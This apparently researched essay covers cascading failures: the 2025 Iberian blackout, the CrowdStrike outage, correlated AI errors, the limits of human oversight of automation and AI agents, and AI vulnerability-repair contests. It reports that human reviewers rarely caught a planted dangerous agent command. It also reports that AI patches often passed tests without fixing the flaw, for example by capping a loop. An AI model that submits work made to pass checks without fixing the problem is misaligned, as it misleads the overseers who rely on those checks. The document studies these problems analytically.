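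Leveson and three colleagues argued in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009) that Perrow was too pessimistic because he treated redundancy, or adding backups, as the engineer's main remedy. Engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify a design or loosen the coupling. The disagreement depends on whether people can find enough of the dangerous interactions beforehand and act on them. This is hard to settle with evidence, because nobody can observe the accidents that good design prevented, and after a real accident an analyst can usually name a missing constraint.

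### The Iberian blackout

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. The blackout affected more than 50 million people and lasted as long as 16 hours in some regions, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. A panel of 49 experts investigated for ENTSO-E, the association of the companies that run Europe's high-voltage grids, and published its final report in March 2026. The panel found many interacting causes, most of them related to voltage.

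Voltage in an alternating-current grid depends on reactive power, which is energy that flows back and forth without doing useful work. Supplying reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. Long power lines supply it when they carry little current and absorb it when they carry a lot. Voltages therefore tend to be high when lines are lightly loaded, and disconnecting a generator that absorbs reactive power raises them further.

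In the half hour before the blackout, power on the European grid swung back and forth in two episodes. Operators in Spain and France calmed the swings by reducing Spain's exports and reconnecting lines within Spain. Both measures left the lines more lightly loaded, so voltages rose. Many of Spain's wind and solar plants also ran at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, whatever the voltage was. Absorbing reactive power keeps voltage down, and a plant that halved its output absorbed only half as much.

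The times and amounts in the next table come mainly from Power Magazine and the panel's media briefing, ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026).

| Time | What happened | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| From 12:32:00 | Large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 MW, and small ones reduce output or disconnect, removing another 208 MW | They absorb less reactive power, and voltages rise |
| 12:32:57 | Overvoltage protection disconnects a transformer near Granada, and 355 MW of generation with it | Voltages rise further |
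| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 MW | Voltages rise further |
| 12:33:17–18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect, removing 928 MW | Overvoltage spreads across most of Spain |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe, and frequency drops | Automatic load shedding starts |
| 12:33:21 | Protection disconnects the alternating-current lines to France | Spain and Portugal can no longer draw on the rest of Europe |
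| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France, which was still exporting power, disconnects | The collapse is complete within seconds |

The plants behind the Granada transformer had been absorbing 165 megavolt-amperes of reactive power, according to *The Iberian Blackout* (2025), an engineering analysis. The voltage on the main 400 kV grid was 417.9 kV, within the normal European range. But the *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) by EPRI, an American electricity research institute, explains that quick changes on the 400 kV grid caused overvoltage on the 220 kV side and triggered protection there. A relay on that side could disconnect a plant while the voltage on the main grid was still normal.

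The three large disconnections removed 2,010 MW of generation. Spanish rules require the grid to survive a sudden loss of 3,000 MW after a short circuit (Rouco, 2026, *The blackout of the Iberian Peninsula on April 28, 2025*). The grid couldn't survive the smaller loss because it lost reactive power absorption along with the generation.

*INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026), a blog post that reproduces part of the panel's report, reports that voltage in Spain was more than 10% above its nominal level for 16 seconds. The official system for classifying grid incidents counts high voltage as a violation only after 30 seconds, so the overvoltage that caused the blackout was too brief to count as one.

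#### Did load shedding make it worse?

Automatic load shedding disconnects customers when the grid's frequency falls, but on 28 April the frequency fell only after the voltage had caused many generators to disconnect. *Rethinking the green power grid for stability, not just for climate* (2026) attributes the early failures in the blackout to voltage and the later ones to frequency.

Load shedding, once it started, could have raised the voltage further, since customers' equipment absorbs reactive power and power lines supply more of it when they are lightly loaded. The Spanish government's investigation, as quoted in Industrial News' *Iberia blackout caused by ‘overvoltage’ and ‘chain reaction’ says Spain*, concluded that load shedding may have contributed to the surge in this way. EPRI makes the same point about grids with poor voltage control in general, but doesn't apply it to this event.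 ENTSO-E's briefing lists the further loss of reactive power absorption by customers and generators among the causes, but doesn't attribute that loss to load shedding. It says only that the defence plans were "unable to stop the blackout due to its overvoltage nature".

Load shedding therefore probably did some harm, but it can't have started the collapse, because the generators had already disconnected. In Leveson's terms, the load-shedding relays' process model included frequency but not voltage, so they could not detect that shedding load, the right response to a shortage of power, was wrong when voltage was too high.

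Load shedding can fail even in the kind of emergency it was built for. In July 2025, part of the Czech grid was cut off from the rest with far less generation than demand. Load shedding started, but according to ENTSO-E's *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026), the imbalance was too large and the area collapsed immediately.

#### Protection settings

Spain allowed its 400 kV grid to reach 435 kV at times, whereas most of Europe keeps to a maximum of 420 kV. Generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. The grid could therefore be at a permitted voltage while some of its generators were about to disconnect, which the rules also permitted.

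Many protections also broke the rules. The panel found that some generators had overvoltage thresholds below the required level, and some disconnected instantly instead of allowing time for a brief spike to pass. Each owner had a reason to choose a cautious setting, because overvoltage can wreck expensive equipment, while a needless disconnection does little harm on a normal day. It harms everyone else only when many plants disconnect together.

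A simple model shows why the settings matter so much. Suppose that each megawatt that disconnects raises the voltage enough to disconnect another k megawatts. If k is less than 1, the cascade eventually stops, and the total loss is:

total loss = initial loss ÷ (1 − k)

If each megawatt lost causes another k megawatts to disconnect, an initial loss of 355 MW grows to 710 MW when k is 0.5 and to 3,550 MW when k is 0.9. If k is 1 or more, the cascade continues until no vulnerable generators remain. Real grids are far less regular, but the model explains how a grid can withstand many disconnections and then collapse after one that looks no different. Higher disconnection thresholds, short delays before disconnection, and anything that absorbs reactive power quickly all reduce k.

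#### Recommendations for more automation

Spain had equipment that could have lowered the voltage: shunt reactors, which are large coils that absorb reactive power. At 12:32 only about 58% of their capacity was in use. Operators had disconnected some of them minutes earlier, when the swings briefly made voltages too low. Operators in Spain switch the reactors by hand, and they didn't have enough time to reconnect them. The panel recommends switching them automatically.

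The panel, which cannot enforce its recommendations, also wants generators to adjust their reactive power in response to the voltage. Wind and solar plants can do this if their owners turn the function on. Some conventional power stations also need to improve, since several large ones met their reactive power targets less than 75% of the time. The panel recommends requiring rooftop solar panels to stay connected through brief periods of high voltage, and requiring grid operators to verify protection settings and investigate any unexpected disconnection on an ordinary day. Defence plans should detect fast changes in voltage as well as frequency, and should avoid disconnecting neighbourhoods that supply more solar power than they use, because disconnecting them makes a shortage worse.

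#### Could better design have prevented it?

The evidence from Spain mostly favours Leveson on this question. The panel found in simulations that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. Rouco's simulations suggest that one southern substation could have tolerated the loss of about 2,760 MW, instead of about 1,270 MW, if five gas-fired plants had been running as they were two days later. Endesa and Iberdrola, two large generating companies, commissioned both that work and EPRI's review, and they had an interest in analyses that blamed the grid operator. The operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), called for a review of generators' protection settings, but both sides described faults that people could have fixed.

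There were also warnings. On 22 and 24 April, voltages at a substation in western Spain swung by tens of kilovolts within minutes. After Spain and Portugal separated from the European grid in July 2021, investigators recommended checking whether small generators met the mandatory requirements, according to the *Final report power system separation Iberia Continental Europe 24 July 2021* from ACER, the EU's agency for energy regulators. Perrow would probably have replied that organisations often fail to act on warnings, and that warnings are much easier to interpret afterwards. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) calls this the first blackout in continental Europe to involve a cascade of disconnections and rising voltages. Perrow classed power grids as tightly coupled but fairly simple in their interactions, which fits a grid of a few hundred large power stations better than one with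 many rooftop solar panels.

### CrowdStrike: one update, 8.5 million crashes

In Spain, each disconnection made the next one more likely. Protections can also fail together because of a shared cause, without affecting one another. A clear recent example of such a common-cause failure is the faulty update that the security company CrowdStrike released on 19 July 2024.

CrowdStrike's Falcon software monitors computers for signs of an attack and can block malicious programs automatically. The company keeps it current by quickly sending out small files that describe new attack techniques, without changing the software itself. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes how one of these files crashed computers running Falcon.

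The new file contained a rule that compared 21 pieces of information with set patterns, but the software supplied only 20. Earlier files had the same mismatch but caused no trouble because they accepted any value for the 21st item, so the software never tried to read it. The new rule required a specific value, so the software tried to read an item that didn't exist, and Windows crashed.

CrowdStrike's tests had missed the problem because they too accepted any value in that position. A separate program checked each file before release, but it relied on the assumption that the software would supply all 21 items. Several layers of testing therefore had the same gap, and earlier successful releases provided no evidence about the untested case.

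Microsoft counted 8.5 million Windows machines affected by the CrowdStrike outage (Vumetric, *CrowdStrike engages external experts, details causes of massive outage*, 2024). This was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks, which buy this kind of protection because a successful attack on them would be very harmful. Backup computers did not help if they ran the same software.

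CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but most of the machines that had crashed couldn't download the correction. Part of Falcon starts early during boot to catch malware that also starts early, so the computer usually crashed again before it could connect to CrowdStrike. Staff had to start machines in recovery mode and delete the file, often one machine at a time, and many also had to find the key to an encrypted disk. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that more than 97% of its Windows sensors were online by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July, close to the normal level.

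#### What a staged release would have changed

CrowdStrike now sends each new file to a small group first and checks the results before widening the release. If it had sent the faulty file to one machine in 1,000, about 8,500 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The crashes came soon after the file arrived, so even an hour's wait would probably have exposed the problem. A staged release is a partial answer to Perrow because nobody has to foresee the interaction or think of the right test, as long as someone notices the damage while it is still small.

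A staged release also delays protection against new attacks. The customers who receive the file last stay vulnerable for longer, and a very fast attack could reach them before the file does. Customers can now choose when to receive these files, so a hospital could wait a few hours while a company under attack installs them at once. But if every customer waits for others to go first, nobody finds a fault in the file, so the company releasing the files still needs a first group that is large and varied enough to reveal problems.

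A staged release is also much less useful against faults that stay hidden. If the new rule had crashed computers only on the first day of the month, the file could have passed every stage and reached everyone before it did any harm.

### AI responders built on the same models

Organisations that use AI to respond to threats may have a hidden fault of this kind. Suppose 100 companies each have an AI agent that isolates computers during an attack, and each agent misjudges 1% of new situations. If their errors are independent, an average of one agent will be wrong in each new situation, and the chance of ten or more being wrong at once is less than one in ten million. If all the agents use the same model and make the same errors, all 100 will be wrong together in 1% of new situations. The average number of errors is the same, but 100 companies disconnecting their computers on the same afternoon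 could do far more harm than 100 such mistakes spread over a year.

Real models fall somewhere between these extremes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models picking at random among the three wrong ones would agree a third of the time. Models from the same developer tended to make similar errors, but so did the larger and more accurate models from different developers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more alike as their abilities improve.

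Both papers suggest that buying AI systems from two suppliers provides less independence than it appears to, though neither tested models in emergencies, where errors could be either more or less similar than on exam questions. Shared errors would also make two-out-of-three voting less reliable, as they do with sensors.

Financial authorities have similar concerns about markets. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, warns in *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that widespread use of the same models and data could make firms' trading, lending and pricing more alike. It also warns about dependence on a few suppliers. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee said that AI could lead firms to take similar positions and behave alike under stress, which would amplify a shock. Neither body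 identified a crash that AI had caused in this way.

One experiment by Federal Reserve economists suggests that AI traders might cause fewer bubbles than people do. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Hansen and Lee gave language models a trading task on which people often ignore their own information and follow the crowd. The models mostly relied on their own information, although they could be led to follow the crowd when instructed to maximise profit. However, traders can act together without copying one another, since a thousand copies of a model that receive the same news may each independently decide to sell.

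An attacker who finds an input that fools a widely used model can use it against every organisation that relies on that model, without studying each one's defences. Organisations can reduce the danger by having a fixed rule or a different kind of sensor confirm an AI agent's drastic actions. Limiting each agent's authority would help less, because 100 agents can each stay within their limits and still overwhelm a shared system. Somebody would have to limit their combined effect, as a grid operator might limit how much generation may disconnect at once.

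### When acting together stops a cascade

Simultaneous action also makes many protections work. In the 2010 flash crash, a five-second trading pause may have helped end the fall in futures prices because it applied to everyone at once. If each trader had decided separately whether to pause, those who stopped would have left even fewer buyers for those who kept selling.

Power grids provide clearer examples. In 2022 a fault on the Swedish grid lasted seven seconds, a very long time for a short circuit. EPRI reports that 35 devices for adjusting reactive power switched automatically in quick succession. Voltages briefly went too low and too high, but the coordinated switching helped prevent a collapse, and no customers lost power. In January 2021, Europe's grid split in two, and frequency fell in the western part. Large factories in France and Italy that had agreed in advance to lose power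 in an emergency disconnected automatically, which reduced demand by about 1.7 GW. ENTSO-E (2021) credits swift coordination between grid operators with preventing any major effect on consumers.

T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* notes that protective devices kept the loss of synchronism on 28 April 2025 from spreading deeper into Europe. Disconnecting the lines to France cut Spain and Portugal off when they most needed help, but France lost power only briefly and in a small area.

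The devices in Sweden and the generators in Spain both reacted automatically to local measurements, and many of them acted within seconds of one another. Each Swedish device tended to bring the voltage back towards normal, while each Spanish disconnection pushed it further away. Before installing a protection, engineers can check which effect it would have by working out how the shared voltage, frequency or price would change if every similar device acted at the same moment.

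Automatic devices can overcorrect when they all respond at once. If every shunt reactor in a region connected at the first sign of high voltage, the voltage could drop too low, and the reactors might then all disconnect again. EPRI says designers have to choose the size and location of the devices carefully to prevent this. Designers can also give neighbouring devices slightly different delays, so that the first few have time to correct the voltage before the rest respond.

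## Human supervision and override

The usual proposal for preventing failures like these is to have a person watch the machine and step in when it goes wrong. The person then has to notice the mistake and take a better action in time. Both tasks are harder than they seem, and reliable automation can add to the difficulty.

### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, gave the classic explanation of why. Lisanne Bainbridge was a psychologist who studied the operators of industrial plants, and her argument goes roughly like this:

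1. Designers automate what they can and leave people the rest, which is mostly watching the machine and taking over when it fails.
2. People are bad at watching for rare events. Even a highly motivated person can't concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens.
3. Skills fade without practice. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new setting, but one who is out of practice overshoots, corrects too far and may set it swinging.
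4. People who haven't been controlling a process don't know its current state well. Operators of manual plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it.
5. People usually have to take over when something has already gone wrong. They then need unusual actions, and therefore more skill than normal operation requires.

Automation therefore leaves people with a job that only someone already running the process could do well. Bainbridge suspected that this problem was not yet visible in the early automated plants because their supervisors had once run plants by hand, experience that later generations would lack. She thought the most reliable systems might need the most operator training, since their operators would get the least practice at work. Three decades later, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* found that technology had become faster and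 more reliable but the ironies remained.

The argument has less force when there is a safe state. Pressing a stop button takes much less skill than landing an aircraft, and Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap. If a failure unfolds within seconds, she thinks only a reliable automatic response is adequate. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thinks they shouldn't build the process.

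### How well people take over

Researchers have tested the argument by giving people different amounts of automation and then making it fail. The best-known summary is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues later defended it against critics in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. The meta-analysis ranked the conditions in each experiment by how much the machine did and by how well people performed, then compared the two rankings. A score of +1 means more automation always went with better performance, and −1 means it always went with worse performance.

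The average score was +0.51 while the automation worked, but −0.34 when it failed and people had to do the task by hand. With more automation, people also tended to be less aware of what was happening (−0.29).

The trade-off looked much steeper in the six experiments where the machine went from analysing information to choosing the action. The scores were +0.68 when the automation worked and −0.90 after it broke down. This suggests people should keep choosing the actions if they may have to take over. However, only two of the six experiments seem to have measured performance after a breakdown, so the −0.90 is a weak basis for a design rule.

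Most of the 18 experiments also used students. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) did not find the trade-off when experienced operators performed realistic tasks in a full nuclear plant simulator. Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test of the effect. How strongly the effect applies to professionals is still uncertain.

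### Automation bias

A supervisor can also fail through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. It leads people to miss problems the machine doesn't flag and to follow its recommendations when they are wrong.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments on automation bias and on complacency, which means monitoring a machine too little. Complacency appeared mainly when other tasks competed for people's attention. Both problems affected experts as well as novices. Simple practice didn't eliminate complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias.

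In an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), students monitored gauges in a simple flight simulator. Some of them had a computer that usually told them when to act. When it failed to alert them, they responded correctly to 59% of events, compared with 97% for students who had only the gauges. The students with the computer also followed about 65% of its wrong instructions, even though the gauges were always right and showed the mistake.

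Experienced professionals can make similar errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. A real product that was wrong 30% of the time would probably lose its users' trust, so these figures may overstate the danger in hospitals.

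Other evidence is more encouraging. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. In all four, experts did tasks from their own jobs, whereas in many of the nine, paid online workers judged unfamiliar questions, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Low motivation probably explains part of the bias, though it explains the radiologists' bias less convincingly.

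*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics, where a comparison of doctors' notes detected no sign that the doctors had simply adopted the chatbot's assessments. The comparison didn't measure how many of the chatbot's mistakes the doctors caught, and doctors can miss mistakes even when they don't copy its assessments.

### People supervising AI agents

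Coding agents have made this kind of supervision routine. Claude Code, a program from the AI company Anthropic, writes and runs code for its users and can ask permission before each action. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. That rate alone is little evidence of how well users supervise the program, because most requests are harmless.

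Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic published these figures to support its decision to ask users for permission less often, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also weren't working on their own code and had less to lose than a real user. Even so, only a very large correction would turn 13.6% into reliable protection. The drop during long sessions fits what Bainbridge would have expected.

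A reviewer this weak lowers the threshold for acting without waiting for review. In the earlier example, with about ten false alarms for every real one, waiting for a perfect reviewer was worthwhile unless the delay did more than ten times as much harm as a wrong action. If the reviewer approved all the right actions but stopped only 13.6% of the wrong ones, the threshold would fall to about 1.4 times.

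People do better when a failure is visible. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent. Sometimes the agent's code was correct, sometimes it visibly failed the automatic checks, and sometimes it had a defect the checks missed. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others found evidence of the defect but misinterpreted it.

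In earlier interviews for the same project, several people said they hadn't realised they weren't checking properly until something went obviously wrong. One of them started verifying more carefully after an AI system cited an article that didn't exist. Asking supervisors is therefore a poor way to find out whether they are paying attention.

### The Patriot shootdowns

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot batteries, which fire missiles at aircraft and incoming missiles, shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March, a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. On 2 April, Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Between the two shootdowns, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired at the radar, but nobody was hurt.

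A person approved the missile that hit the Tornado. The Patriot software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the crew had about a minute to decide. According to the British board of inquiry, the Tornado's identification signal had probably failed. The crew also lacked a wider picture of the airspace because some of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. Their training had emphasised reacting quickly and trusting the system.

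A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2005 that this way of operating suited a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for the war in Iraq. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriots engaged only nine ballistic missiles. Almost everything in the sky was friendly, so even a fairly accurate classifier would have produced many false alarms.

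The F/A-18 case involved a different confusion. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), crews were keeping their launchers on standby after the loss of the Tornado. When the software reported a ballistic missile, an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready but hadn't yet decided to fire. One battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as its launchers were ready. The officer still had the authority to decide whether to fire, but didn't know that the order to get ready would cause the battery to fire.

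### The Überlingen collision

More distrust of automated systems might have saved the Tornado, but it would have made the collision over Überlingen in southern Germany more likely. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo jet were approaching each other at 36,000 feet. Both carried TCAS, which detects nearby aircraft and issues a command to climb or descend if a collision is imminent. When two aircraft have it, their units exchange signals so that one crew gets a command to climb and the other to descend.

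A Swiss air traffic controller noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev to descend. About seven seconds later, TCAS issued commands for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew descended. On the Tupolev, the co-pilot pointed out the command to climb, but the controller repeated his instruction and the crew kept descending. The planes collided about 36 seconds after the first TCAS commands, killing all 71 people aboard the two aircraft.

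The controller didn't know what TCAS had told either crew. He was working alone at two workstations, and maintenance had disabled an automatic collision warning and the main telephone lines. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger on their own equipment but couldn't reach him. The Tupolev's crew had to choose between the controller's instruction and the TCAS command, and German investigators found that the rules for such conflicts were incomplete and partly contradictory. A similar conflict had nearly caused a collision over Japan in January 2001.

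In November 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for air travel, clarified that pilots must follow a TCAS command at once, even if it contradicts the controller, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction to the command. Once a crew reports that it is following TCAS, the controller must not try to change that aircraft's flight path until the crew reports that the conflict is over.

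TCAS deserves priority over air traffic control because it has more recent information and coordinates both aircraft. A crew that decides for itself can undo that coordination. Pilots still fly the manoeuvre, so this is not full automation. The rule applies only to collision avoidance. A general rule to follow the computer would have been disastrous on the 737 MAX, where pilots needed to override MCAS.

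### Can oversight requirements make things worse?

Many governments require human oversight of automated decisions, as the EU's AI Act does for some systems. Ben Green examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and argues that people usually can't provide the protection these policies depend on. Officials can still point to the human supervisor to defend a flawed algorithm that they might otherwise have to abandon. If the algorithm then causes harm, the supervisor may be blamed instead of whoever built or bought it.

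Green bases his argument partly on experiments like the one he ran with Yiling Chen in 2019, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also discusses. Participants read pretrial case files with or without an algorithm's risk score. Those who saw the score predicted less accurately than the algorithm alone, and they couldn't judge the algorithm's accuracy well.

He would make agencies show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision and that any proposed human oversight works in practice. The public could then review the evidence, and a democratic body would have to approve the system before the agency could use it.

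People do sometimes catch an automated system's mistakes. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault had produced some wrong risk scores. The call workers were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones, even when disagreeing required a supervisor's approval. They had other information, including what the caller had said and the family's records.

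Others accept that oversight often fails but think that organisations can fix it. Sterz and colleagues (2024) say in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that a supervisor needs the power to change the outcome, enough understanding of the situation, self-control and suitable intentions. Green's objection also applies to his own proposal, since a legislature's approval could make a flawed algorithm look legitimate too. A legislature also can't check individual cases.

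These replies show that human oversight can work under the right conditions. Agencies still need evidence that a particular workplace meets those conditions, so Green's case for making them prove it still looks strong.

### What makes an override real

A supervisor needs enough time to understand the situation as well as to act. Someone who reviews 500 alerts in an eight-hour shift has less than a minute for each one, even without breaks. An override button that works instantly doesn't help much if the supervisor needs ten minutes to decide whether to press it and the harm happens within five.

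The supervisor also needs information that doesn't come from the machine. The Patriot crew had little beyond the system's classification, but the hotline workers could compare the score with the records. The machine's explanations are a weak substitute for such information. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, notes that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, guided people in checking its answers, and concludes that it is hard to give human judges meaningful help.

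Operators have to practice taking control themselves. Bainbridge suggests letting them control the process by hand for part of every shift, or using a simulator if that isn't practical. Trainers can't simulate a fault that nobody has thought of, so for extreme situations she recommends teaching general strategies instead of specific responses. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) notes that supervisors are typically either experts in the subject or people trained to detect AI failures. A doctor may know the right diagnosis without knowing how the software tends to fail, so some jobs may need both kinds of training.

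Authority means having both permission to intervene and a control that works. Knight Capital's senior staff had permission to stop the firm's trading but couldn't find the source of the orders quickly enough. A junior employee may have a stop button within reach but no clear right to use it.

Finally, using the override shouldn't carry a penalty. An operator who shuts down a plant needlessly has to explain a visible loss, while one who accepts a bad recommendation can blame the computer. A rule that protects operators who make good-faith mistakes would reduce the pressure to accept the recommendation. Even a small inconvenience can discourage people from overriding a system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort.

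The next table compares three common arrangements by these criteria.

| What the supervisor needs | Human in the loop | Human on the loop | Review afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough time | Yes, if the action can wait and the queue is short | Only if harm builds up slowly or there is a long veto window | Yes, but the first harm has already happened |
| Independent information | Often missing: the reviewer may see only the machine's summary | Often missing, though the action's first effects may reveal a mistake | Usually the best: reviewers can gather records and see the outcome |
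| Practice | Frequent practice at approving, but little at taking over | Very little without drills | Practice at judging cases, but none at emergency control |
| Authority | Strong on paper: nothing happens without approval | Depends on a working stop control and clear permission to use it | Can reverse some actions and change the rules for next time |
| No penalty | Difficult: every refusal delays somebody's work | Difficult: a needless stop is easy to see | Easier, unless reviewers have to criticise colleagues or their employer |

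Approval beforehand suits actions that can wait and are hard to undo, such as shipping a flagged DNA order. Watching and intervening suits slower processes, such as pumping water out of a reservoir, where an operator can see a mistake developing and stop it partway. Review afterwards can't protect against a single irreversible mistake, but it is often the best use of people's time for quick, frequent and reversible actions because reviewers can study a sample of cases properly.

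Organisations can also measure whether their supervisors catch errors. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends testing the quality of oversight. One method is to plant known errors, but Bainbridge warns that making a computer fail more often on purpose would lead operators to distrust it. Some airport X-ray machines get around this by occasionally adding a fake weapon to the image of a real bag, then immediately notifying the screener that it was a test. Screeners get practice, and their managers learn how many weapons they miss. If a company's supervisors catch only one planted error in seven, as in Anthropic's experiment, it shouldn't count on them to stop most real errors.

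## AI agents that find and repair software vulnerabilities

AI agents do more emergency work in computer security than in any other field, so computer security is the best available test of whether agents can respond to a societal risk. Most of this work involves vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let an attacker do something the software should prevent, such as reading private files or taking control of a machine.

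Dealing with a vulnerability takes seven steps: finding it, reproducing it to show that it is real, writing a patch, testing the patch, releasing it, installing it on every affected machine, and undoing the patch if it causes problems. The table shows roughly who did each step in late 2026.

| Step | What machines did | What people still did |
|---|---|---|
| Find the flaw | Searched whole programs and reported thousands of suspected flaws | Chose which programs to search |
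| Reproduce it | Built inputs that triggered many of the flaws | Checked whether the flaw mattered in practice |
| Write a patch | Drafted patches, some of them ready to use | Rewrote many of the drafts |
| Test the patch | Checked that the attack now failed and that older tests still passed | Judged whether the patch fixed the cause |
| Release it | Built and distributed the new version | Nearly always decided whether to release it |
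| Install it | Updated most browsers and phones automatically | Tested and scheduled updates for hospitals, factories and power plants |
| Undo it | Sometimes restored the old version after a crash | Noticed subtler faults and decided whether to go back |

Automation decreases towards the bottom of the table, although a patch protects nobody until it is installed. Undoing a patch also carries a risk, because it restores a flaw that attackers may have learned about from the patch.

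### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

The largest public test of the first four steps ended in August 2025. DARPA, the US military's research agency, had invited teams to build systems that find and patch flaws with no human help, and seven of the 42 teams reached the final. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account in *SoK*. They include finalists and organisers, so they aren't neutral, but they had access to the code of all seven systems and the competition's full database.

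The final ran for about 143 hours. The systems worked on real open-source programs in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws, most of them modelled on old ones. Some tasks covered a whole program and others only a recent change to it. Each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models.

A system earned up to two points for an input that made a program crash or misbehave, which proves that a flaw exists. It earned up to six for a patch that fixed the flaw and kept the program working. Both rewards fell over time, reaching half their original value at the deadline. The systems also had to judge whether warnings from other security tools were correct, and to match each flaw with its patch.

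DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the teams together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%). They took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch. They also found 18 real flaws and patched 11 of them. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real flaws and 12 patches.

DARPA gives the cost as about $152 per task. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that this is the cost of any successful task, including those that only prove a flaw exists. The teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $8,300 for each planted flaw they patched. That figure is too high for a single system, because seven teams were repeating one another's work, so the real cost of a patch probably lies between $152 and $8,300.

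The winner, Team Atlanta, scored nearly 80% more than the runner-up, largely because its system kept running. The systems in second and third place were competitive early on but stopped working partway through. Five of the seven teams used less than a quarter of their language-model budget, so money wasn't the main problem. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that reliably applied basic techniques would have finished in the top three.

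### Patches that pass the tests and are still wrong

The accuracy of the teams' patches ranged from 23% to 100%. The team that scored 100% filtered its patches strictly and tested each patched program with random inputs for five minutes before submitting, although it may also have had easier flaws to fix.

For comparison, Zhang and colleagues gave two simpler agents the same flaws, along with inputs that triggered them. They tested the agents' patches automatically, and two people then reviewed the ones that passed. The reviewers rejected 20 of one agent's 53 patches (38%) and 26 of the other's 57 (46%). Both agents used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, and newer models would probably do better.

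Some of the rejected patches stopped the crash without fixing its cause. For example, when a program was stuck in an endless loop, an agent might limit how many times the loop could run. Other patches blocked one route to the flaw but left another open, or changed what the program did. One patch to an image library caused the wrong colours at the edges of pictures, which no test had checked.

The two agents' language-model bills came to about $341. Checking their patches took two person-weeks, and cheaper AI does not reduce that time.

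The competition also penalized mistakes lightly. A team lost only about 6% of its score on a challenge if half its submissions were wrong. This makes sense for encouraging research, but a hospital couldn't use a system that was wrong half the time.

### Repair agents in use

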